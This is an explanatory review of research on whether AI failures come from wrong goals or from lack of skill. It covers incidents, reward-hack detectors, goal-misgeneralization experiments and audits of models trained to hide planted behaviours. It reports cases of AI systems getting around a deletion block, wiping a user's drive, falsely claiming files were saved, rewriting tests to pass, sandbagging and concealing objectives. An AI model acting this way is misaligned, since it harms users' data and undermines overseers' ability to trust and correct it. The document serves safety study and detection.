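A consistent error can come from a lack of skill as well as from a wrong goal. If researchers reran the CoinRun agent on one level, it would probably pass the coin in much the same way each time, whether it was indifferent to coins or unable to recognize them. A wrong goal can also produce inconsistent errors if it affects only some runs. Suppose a system gives the correct answer of 10 in nine runs out of ten, but answers 20 in the tenth because that serves its own goal. The squared bias is 1 and the variance is 9, so the error incoherence is 0.9, which makes the failure look like an accident.

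### Objections to the measure

*The Hot Mess of AI* drew much criticism online, some of it about the word "incoherence". In the ordinary sense, an incoherent agent cannot stick to a plan. But a system that carried out long plans very well would have an error incoherence near 1 if its rare failures were different each time, while a broken program that always prints the same wrong answer would score 0. Critics also pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to vary one's moves unpredictably. One of the paper's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and said it would be more precise to speak of how consistent the errors are across samples.

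Other critics thought the main finding might only reflect task difficulty. People and models both make more random mistakes on harder tasks, so the share of variance would rise even if wrong goals were no less common. The experiment compared attempts at the same question to control for difficulty, but one critic explained the result differently. A short argument may lead to only one or two of the available answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering, and the experiment does not rule this out.

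A consistent error can come from a lack of ability, which is the most important objection for diagnosis. In the experiment with the mathematical function, the smallest models had a large bias because they were too weak to learn the task, so it would be odd to call them misaligned.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a coauthor of the paper, replied that parts of the blog post summarizing the work had been sloppy, and apologized. In the revised version, Hägele and colleagues refer to incoherence in errors and call the relationship with model intelligence inconsistent. But Sohl-Dickstein defended the research itself. The measure describes the kind of errors that remain, separately from how many there are. He expects that simple quantities researchers can track as models grow will predict the failures of future systems better than thought experiments do. And if a powerful model's failures were mostly inconsistent,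 any goal it picked up by accident would at least be unlikely to persist from one run to the next.

Sohl-Dickstein found the objection about ability confusing, because a lack of ability can itself make a system tend to behave in a certain way. That answer is fair if the aim is to predict what a system will do, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to teach the system a skill or change its goal.

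The results are also weak evidence about how common wrong goals are, because the researchers chose tasks with clear targets and did not think that training had rewarded the wrong thing on any of them. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable, because better models will pursue the badly chosen target more accurately.

### Classifying real incidents

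People who investigate incidents outside the laboratory often have a record of only one run and may be unable to repeat it or retrain the system. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) faced this problem on a large scale in *Scheming in the wild*, when they searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts in which users shared evidence of AI systems scheming. They define *scheming* as covertly pursuing misaligned goals, but they also counted behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned.

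The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored those from 0 to 9. After merging duplicate reports, they had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

The researchers instructed Claude to assume a mundane error when in doubt. A post could score no more than 3 if an innocent explanation was at least as plausible as scheming, and could reach 5 only if scheming was more plausible. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. If the researchers had required a score of 6, they would have counted only 182.

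Two experts rated 52 of the posts to check the scoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77. Claude therefore seems to apply the instructions about as reliably as an expert. But raters can agree about a transcript and still be wrong about what caused the behaviour.

Some of the incidents show how hard it is to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. A user asked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs. Antigravity had run the command on the whole drive instead of one project folder, so a misunderstanding explains this well. In another case, an AI system recognized that it was blocked from deleting files and found a different way to delete them. It may still not have understood that the user wanted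 the files kept.

In a third case, Claude Opus 4.6 said it had saved some files when it had not. The user twice asked it to verify this, and both times it said the files were saved. The data was later lost. The model may have been deceiving the user or may have lost track of what it had done. A version of the retraining test could help here. If the model reported the truth whenever someone told it to list the folder's contents before answering, it had the skill to check and had not used it, though this would not show that it meant to deceive anyone.

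Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that limited ability may better explain the most harmful incidents they found, such as database deletions. They think the line between following instructions badly and pursuing a different goal is inherently blurred. They also expect innocent explanations to become less convincing as models improve, because a capable model is less likely to misread a simple request.

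Their default keeps ordinary mistakes that look sinister out of the count. It also excludes any wrong goal that looks like an ordinary mistake, so the 698 incidents can't be used to estimate how often people confuse a wrong goal with incompetence.

### Blunders that training may have taught

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that many of an AI's apparently stupid mistakes come from wrong goals rather than a lack of skill. It gives the hypothetical example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone might have aimed badly. Or it might have learned to shoot people in hats, because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians did not, and the child was wearing one.

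One of its examples is hallucination, in which a language model makes up facts. A model can write "I don't know", but training rewards correct guesses and gives nothing for admitting ignorance. Similarly, models can disagree with users, but human raters prefer agreement. A coding agent that rewrites the tests so that its program passes may have learned that the goal is to pass tests. Most of these would be specification gaming in the terms used so far, because the feedback rewarded the wrong thing.

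The retraining test supports this view for some failures more than others. Flattery is a good candidate for a goal failure, because OpenAI was able to limit it in GPT-4o by changing the model's standing instructions, without teaching it anything new. Hallucination is harder to classify. Writing "I don't know" takes no skill, but a model has to recognize the limits of its knowledge to write it only when its answer would otherwise be wrong.

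The essay suggests that models partly have this skill, because activity associated with lying appears inside them when they hallucinate. But the agents that Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues tested often didn't seem to realize they lacked necessary details. An invented answer could therefore reflect both a poor incentive and a real lack of skill. The essay acknowledges that a coding agent may sincerely try to help but not understand that the user wants to keep some files.

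One reader objected that if any departure from ideal behaviour counts as misalignment, then so does an ordinary software bug. The reader thought the concept was useful only because it picked out a new kind of failure, in which a machine behaves as if it were actively hostile. The essay does not go quite that far, since it treats the drone that cannot aim as merely incapable, but it counts much more as misalignment than Shaffer Shane and colleagues' classifier would.

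Other researchers extend the idea of capability instead. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) counts forming the right goal as one of four capabilities that an agent needs. An agent that replaces part of its task with a simpler proxy lacks this capability. Another is keeping hold of a goal, which an agent fails to do if an obstacle or a complicated subtask makes it lose track of what it set out to do. The agent forms these goals while working rather than acquiring them in training, but the two kinds may look the same from the outside. If a coding agent sets out to make the tests pass and forgets about the program, this paper would attribute the failure to a weak capability, while the essay would attribute it to misalignment, even if they agreed on everything the agent did.

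### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If developers mistake a wrong goal for a lack of skill, they will probably try to make the system more skilful, which can make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains this using an agent that plans with two learned models. One predicts the results of the agent's actions, and the other evaluates how good those results would be. Improving the predictions normally reduces mistakes, but if the evaluations are systematically wrong, it makes the agent more effective at reaching the wrong results.

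Developers who mistake a wrong goal for a lack of skill may also underestimate what the system can already do, or wait for the problem to go away. A commenter under *2-D Robustness* expected capability failures to disappear as models grow and goal failures to get worse. If so, waiting would be a serious mistake when the goal is wrong, though reasonable when the system only lacks skill.

Mistaking a lack of skill for a wrong goal mostly wastes effort. The developers of a drone that cannot aim might spend months correcting its choice of targets, and it would still miss. If fine-tuning has made a model forget facts, training it to be more honest will not bring them back. Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore reports of wrong goals. Shaffer Shane and colleagues wanted incidents that would convince a sceptical expert, so it made sense for them to assume a mundane error when in doubt.

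An operator deciding whether an agent may keep running should often investigate an incident even when a wrong goal is the less likely explanation. Suppose that overlooking a wrong goal is nine times as bad as investigating unnecessarily, and let q be the probability that the incident came from a wrong goal. Dismissing the incident then has an expected loss of 9q, and investigating it has an expected loss of 1 − q. These are equal when q is 0.1, so the operator should investigate whenever q is above 10%. A researcher who counts an incident as a wrong goal only when that is the more likely explanation would need q to be above 50%.

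Some precautions are worth taking before anyone knows the cause of a failure. Requiring Antigravity to get the user's confirmation before deleting anything might have saved the photographs, whether or not it had misread the request. The same requirement would protect less against the system that recognized a block on deleting files and found a way around it.

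## Finding a wrong goal when the behaviour looks right

If a wrong goal produces results that every reviewer accepts, nobody looks for a fault, so researchers have sought evidence that ordinary review doesn't supply. They have built automatic alarms, searched for situations in which two goals lead to different behaviour, inspected the internal workings of networks, and audited models in which other researchers had planted a goal. If such evidence exposes wrong goals as readily as incompetence, the common claim that wrong goals are harder to detect holds only for people who lack that evidence.

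### Alarms that compare a system with a trusted one

An alarm may be able to detect a wrong goal without knowing the intended one if it can compare the system with an acceptable one. Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using systems they had trained with flawed rewards. In one simulation, the system controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a main road. The designers want short journeys but reward the system for high average speed. Small networks merge their cars, slowing the other traffic a little. Larger networks stop their cars on the slip road so that the main-road traffic never has to slow down. This raises the average speed but also the average journey time, because the stopped cars are stuck.

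Anyone who monitored only the average speed would prefer the larger networks. The researchers' detectors use neither the speed nor the journey times. They rely on a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. As the unknown system runs, the detector compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situation. One measure of the difference between these sets of probabilities, P and Q, is the Hellinger distance:

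H(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

If the trusted policy accelerates with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1, and the unknown system does the reverse, the distance is 0.4. It is 0 if they always agree and 1 if they never choose the same action. The detector scores the run by the mean of these distances or by their range. The table shows how often three detectors gave a random problematic policy a higher score than a random acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

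| Task | Mean Jensen–Shannon (a similar measure) | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, rewarded for speed | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Another traffic task, with aims wrongly weighted | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID restrictions, with political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Across five tasks, every detector fell below 60% at least once. The samples were small, with 10 to 23 policies per task, but the best detector for one task was often poor at another, so a developer would have to know what kind of failure to expect to choose well.

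These alarms measure only how far a system's behaviour departs from that of a trusted system, so they don't count orderly behaviour as evidence of success. But a system that had found a better way to do the job would also depart from the trusted one, as would a system that was merely confused. The alarms don't distinguish wrong goals from incompetence, and neither is obviously easier to detect this way. They also require a trusted system that can already do the task acceptably, which developers may not have when they train a system to do something new.

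More recent work uses language models as the detectors. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) keeps the idea of looking for anomalies. It introduces 517 records of coding agents' work, 268 of which contain specification gaming. In one, the agent changes a time limit instead of making the program faster. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each record alone and 63% when it could compare several. The score reflects false alarms as well as misses, so it isn't the share of cases caught. Models had more trouble when they had to understand what the code was for than when the gaming was visible in the code's form. People did well on both, which suggests that part of the models' difficulty was working out the intended goal.

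Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, report much better results on a broader collection. They gave six general-purpose language models 5,021 examples of gamed and honest work. The best model ranked a gamed example as more suspicious than an honest one 96% of the time, and more than 93% of its verdicts were correct. On two sets of long records of agents using tools, one of which was Deshpande and colleagues' set, the four strongest models that judged every source caught a share of gamed runs 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other material. Length may not be the reason, because these records also differed from the rest in other ways, but they most resemble the work that companies now give to agents.

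Quan and colleagues also trained a small model as a detector. After training on free-form answers, it was almost perfect on new answers of that kind but slightly worse than guessing on multiple-choice ones. The pattern reversed when it was trained on multiple-choice answers. A detector can learn features specific to its training examples without learning to recognize gaming in general. Neither benchmark measured how often the same models notice honest mistakes, so we can't tell from the scores which kind of failure is harder for them to detect.

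### Agents that ask for help

An agent's uncertainty could in principle give a warning before the agent does anything wrong. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on the usual levels and another, the expert, on levels with moved coins. The ordinary agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins and could let the expert choose an action whenever it was unsure. In one version, it let the expert choose if the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold based on its behaviour in training.

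Asking for help got the agent more coins, even when it asked rarely. But it usually asked at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin, and it seldom asked when it met the coin in an unusual place. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent detects at the wall that the level is not ending as it should. A simpler explanation is that a coin in the middle of the level makes no difference to an agent whose goal is to go right, so the agent can be quite certain of its next step even as it passes the coin.

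The researchers also tried an anomaly detector that learns what ordinary observations look like. It worked better with the network's internal summary of the screen than with the image itself, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. Neither version clearly beat an agent that asked for help at random moments. Random requests did significantly better than requests based on the agent's uncertainty, probably because they brought in the expert before the agent had passed the coin.

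To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the altered levels to decide when the expert should take over. The first was given the screen image. It called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The second was given only the agent's internal state, and called the expert less often when a coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins lay. Both programs did far better than the other methods, but only the first responded to the coin, which is the main evidence that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

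An agent's own uncertainty seems to be a poor sign of incompetence as well as of wrong goals, so it does not clearly support the common claim that wrong goals are harder to detect. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison. Its 19 tasks include harder CoinRun levels, larger mazes and a robot that stacks blocks of unfamiliar colours, and in these the agent mostly has the right goal but needs more skill. Of 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help, none was best on more than three tasks, and asking at random was again among the strongest. Programs given a view of the agent's surroundings generally made better decisions than those given only its internal state or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to work alone does not develop a useful sense of its own uncertainty.

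### Searching for situations that separate the goals

An alarm can't detect a proxy goal that leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in every situation the system meets. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a training method that searches for situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. It does this by looking for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score.

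The training program keeps a store of levels. It regularly samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest regret. It then trains the agent on the stored levels and updates the estimates. If the agent is a mouse that has learned to run to the corner of a maze, a level with the cheese elsewhere stays in the store, and the mouse trains on it repeatedly until it learns to fetch the cheese. A more advanced version also makes random changes to the stored levels and keeps the changed levels that give high regret.

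The researchers varied the share of levels that separated the two goals in the original supply from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods avoided the problem at 1%, and some did so at lower rates. The most advanced version, which edited levels and used the exact best achievable score, was robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. A person drawing levels at random from that supply would need to look at about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that separated the goals.

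If there are no separating levels to start with, a program that only stores and replays levels can't find any. The editing version can still succeed if its edits can turn an ordinary level into a separating one, for example by moving the cheese.

The estimate of regret can also be wrong. Outside simple games, nobody knows the best achievable score, so the more practical versions use the best score the agent has ever achieved on that level. If a level in Keys and Chests has three chests, and an agent that favours keys has never opened more than one, its true regret is two chests. Its estimated regret is zero, which gives no reason to keep the level. In the experiments, the editing version with this estimate did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary training.

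When the search works, it greatly reduces the advantage that premise 4 gives to wrong goals, because rare separating levels become common in training. It also finds incompetence, since a mouse that gets lost has high regret too. But the search needs a reliable score, which may be missing on unusual levels, where a hand-written reward is most likely to be wrong.

A developer might also narrow the search by predicting which goal a given training process will produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* looks for patterns that could support such predictions in agents from over 100 different training pipelines. It tests each agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, so its results are less likely to depend on one convenient test.

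### What the CoinRun network seemed to value

Inspecting a network might reveal its goal without testing it in unusual situations. An early attempt, *Understanding RL Vision*, applied interpretability tools to a CoinRun agent whose network chooses the next action and estimates the agent's future reward. The tools show which parts of the image raise or lower that estimate. On ordinary levels, the coin raised it, and one internal feature seemed to detect coins. A reader could easily have concluded that the agent's goal was to get the coin.

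jbkjr and Langosco put the same published agent into levels with moved coins. It ignored the coin, just as their own agents did. They then applied the tools to the altered levels, where the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. No single feature detected coins wherever they were. Several responded to images with coins in them, but some of those images also contained buzzsaws or coloured ground. In one recorded run, the estimate may have risen a little at the coin, though far less than just before the wall.

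The original finding was not necessarily a mistake. On ordinary levels, seeing the coin means the reward is near, so a good estimate of future reward should rise whatever the agent is heading for. The agent also does not use this estimate to choose its actions, so the estimate could rise when the coin appeared even if the agent then ran past it. More fundamentally, the coin and the end wall always appeared together in those levels, so inspecting the network on them had much the same limitation as watching the agent play.

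Jacob Hilton, who had helped the team with the tools, agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But in a comment on the post, Hilton pointed out several problems with the inspection. The researchers had trained the published agent on the original version of CoinRun, but the levels with moved coins came from a slightly different later version that lacks some grey squares in a corner of the screen. The test levels were therefore less familiar to the agent than jbkjr and Langosco had realized, and some of the change inside the network may have been unrelated to the coin's position.

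They had also used the altered levels both to select the most important internal features and to measure how much each contributed to the estimate. A coin feature might still have contributed but been too weak for the procedure to select. Hilton suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the altered ones.

Even if the coin's contribution really fell, the reason could be either that the network detected a moved coin less strongly or that it detected the coin but gave it less weight. Hilton thought both were probably happening.

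Hilton also cautioned that the images researchers use to name a feature can be misleading. The tools display the images that activate the feature most strongly. One feature in the original study seemed to respond to buzzsaws because they appeared in all its example images, but it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw. Likewise, a feature only weakly connected to coins could have coins in most of its examples.

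Inspection was therefore most useful when the researchers already had a failure to explain. Before anyone moved the coin, inspection pointed towards the wrong conclusion. Inspection methods have since improved, and researchers have tested them on models whose hidden behaviour the testers already knew.

### Audits of planted goals

In an auditing game, one team gives a language model a hidden goal or habit and other people try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit its reward and conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. In another game that year, auditors who could only send prompts and read the replies failed to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. Games with human auditors are slow, and they are hard to repeat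 because participants can't play again once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 target models to investigate. Each target had one of 14 planted behaviours, which ranged from frequent ones, such as flattering every user, to ones that appeared only in particular situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained the targets not to admit it.

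The auditor could always hold ordinary conversations with the target and set the target's instructions. In most trials it also had one extra tool, which either helped it obtain unusual text from the target or let it examine or alter the target's internal activity. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The table shows success rates across all the targets for some of these tools.

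| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the target's replies, with varied prompts supplied | 51.6% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with varied prompts supplied | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with varied prompts supplied | 58.0% |

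Using conversation alone, the auditor could identify behaviours that appeared in everyday replies. It identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. It rarely identified the behaviour of a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor who does not claim to work at Anthropic may never see that behaviour, so the exposure rate p is close to 0.

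The tool that made the target write users' messages solved this problem by helping the auditor find a separating situation it had not thought of. The target produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, because such users had been common in its training. This gave the auditor the idea of comparing how the target treated people from different companies. The auditor then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one target and 14 of 16 on another.

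Access to the targets' internal activity helped less. On the easiest group of targets, the tools that used it raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made a large difference for one model, which had a hidden bias against regulating AI. The auditor succeeded once in 16 attempts by conversation alone, eight times with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognizable features, and 14 times with one that describes the activity in words. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two tools that elicited text instead.

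More evidence did not always lead to a better conclusion. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The feature tool displayed features related to programming competitions, but the auditor did not work out what these features meant and asked general questions about coding. The tool that encouraged honesty made some targets admit to faults they didn't have, so the auditor followed false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one.

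Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on targets that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% on those that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On the latter group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A developer auditing a new model does not know which group the model resembles.

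Planted behaviours differ from naturally learned goals in ways that could make them easier to find. The researchers planted them with short, narrow training, which tends to change a small, recognizable part of a network. A goal that a model develops over months of training on many tasks might be spread more widely through the network. The auditor also knew there was something to find. And because every target had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none.

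Some of the planted behaviours are hardly goals. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and another invents citations about AI safety, which a user would probably mistake for ignorance. The audits show that special tools can expose some behaviour that ordinary conversation misses. They do not show whether these tools help more in detecting wrong goals than in detecting incompetence, because no audit compared planted goals with planted gaps in skill under the same conditions.

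### Asking the system what it knows

If an AI system understands its situation better than its reviewers do, they might ask it whether something is wrong. But it is hard to train the system to answer honestly about things they can't check. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if the system considers it the most probable one. They contrast an honest system with an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe, like the code-judging agent that learns to predict what the human engineer would say.

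Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that such a system can learn to predict, every fully capable one will become an evaluation simulator, because that earns the most reward. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either kind of system, so even perfect feedback during training cannot guarantee honesty later.

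The second result applies their theorem about goals that training cannot distinguish, so it too assumes a method with no preference among systems that do equally well in training. Real methods favour some solutions over others, and if honesty were simpler to learn than predicting the evaluator, they might usually produce honest systems. The theorem does not establish how likely either outcome is. It also does not rule out methods that use evidence from inside the network as well as behaviour, which Friedl and colleagues suggest researching.

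"Fully capable" is a strong assumption too. It means the system chooses the best policy for its training objective under every possible change in conditions, which no real system does. The proofs also assume that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes, that it and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. A real system might have concepts that people lack, and then it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

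These assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to current models, but the practical problem can arise even when they don't fully hold. A reviewer who asks a system about its goal usually cannot check the answer independently. A reassuring reply is then weak evidence, because it could also come from a system trained to satisfy reviewers or from an honest system that doesn't know its own faults.

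### How far present methods would notice a higher risk

Companies already combine several of these kinds of evidence when they decide whether a model is safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models probably lack strong abilities they could use covertly, and that severe misalignment affecting their behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone undiscovered. It argues separately that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. But it lists among its limitations that such misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that models might recognize tests more often than the company believes. Both would make a wrong goal less likely to affect behaviour in the cases people check.

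METR's reviewers examined this argument in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had indeed been low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

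The review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The internal version contained examples withheld from the public that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

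Jurkovic and colleagues therefore relied more on what the models could not do than on evidence that their goals were right. That is reasonable if establishing the limits of a model's skill is easier than ruling out a wrong goal. But the conclusion then depends on measuring skill accurately, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The reassurance will also weaken as models become more capable, even if their goals stay the same.
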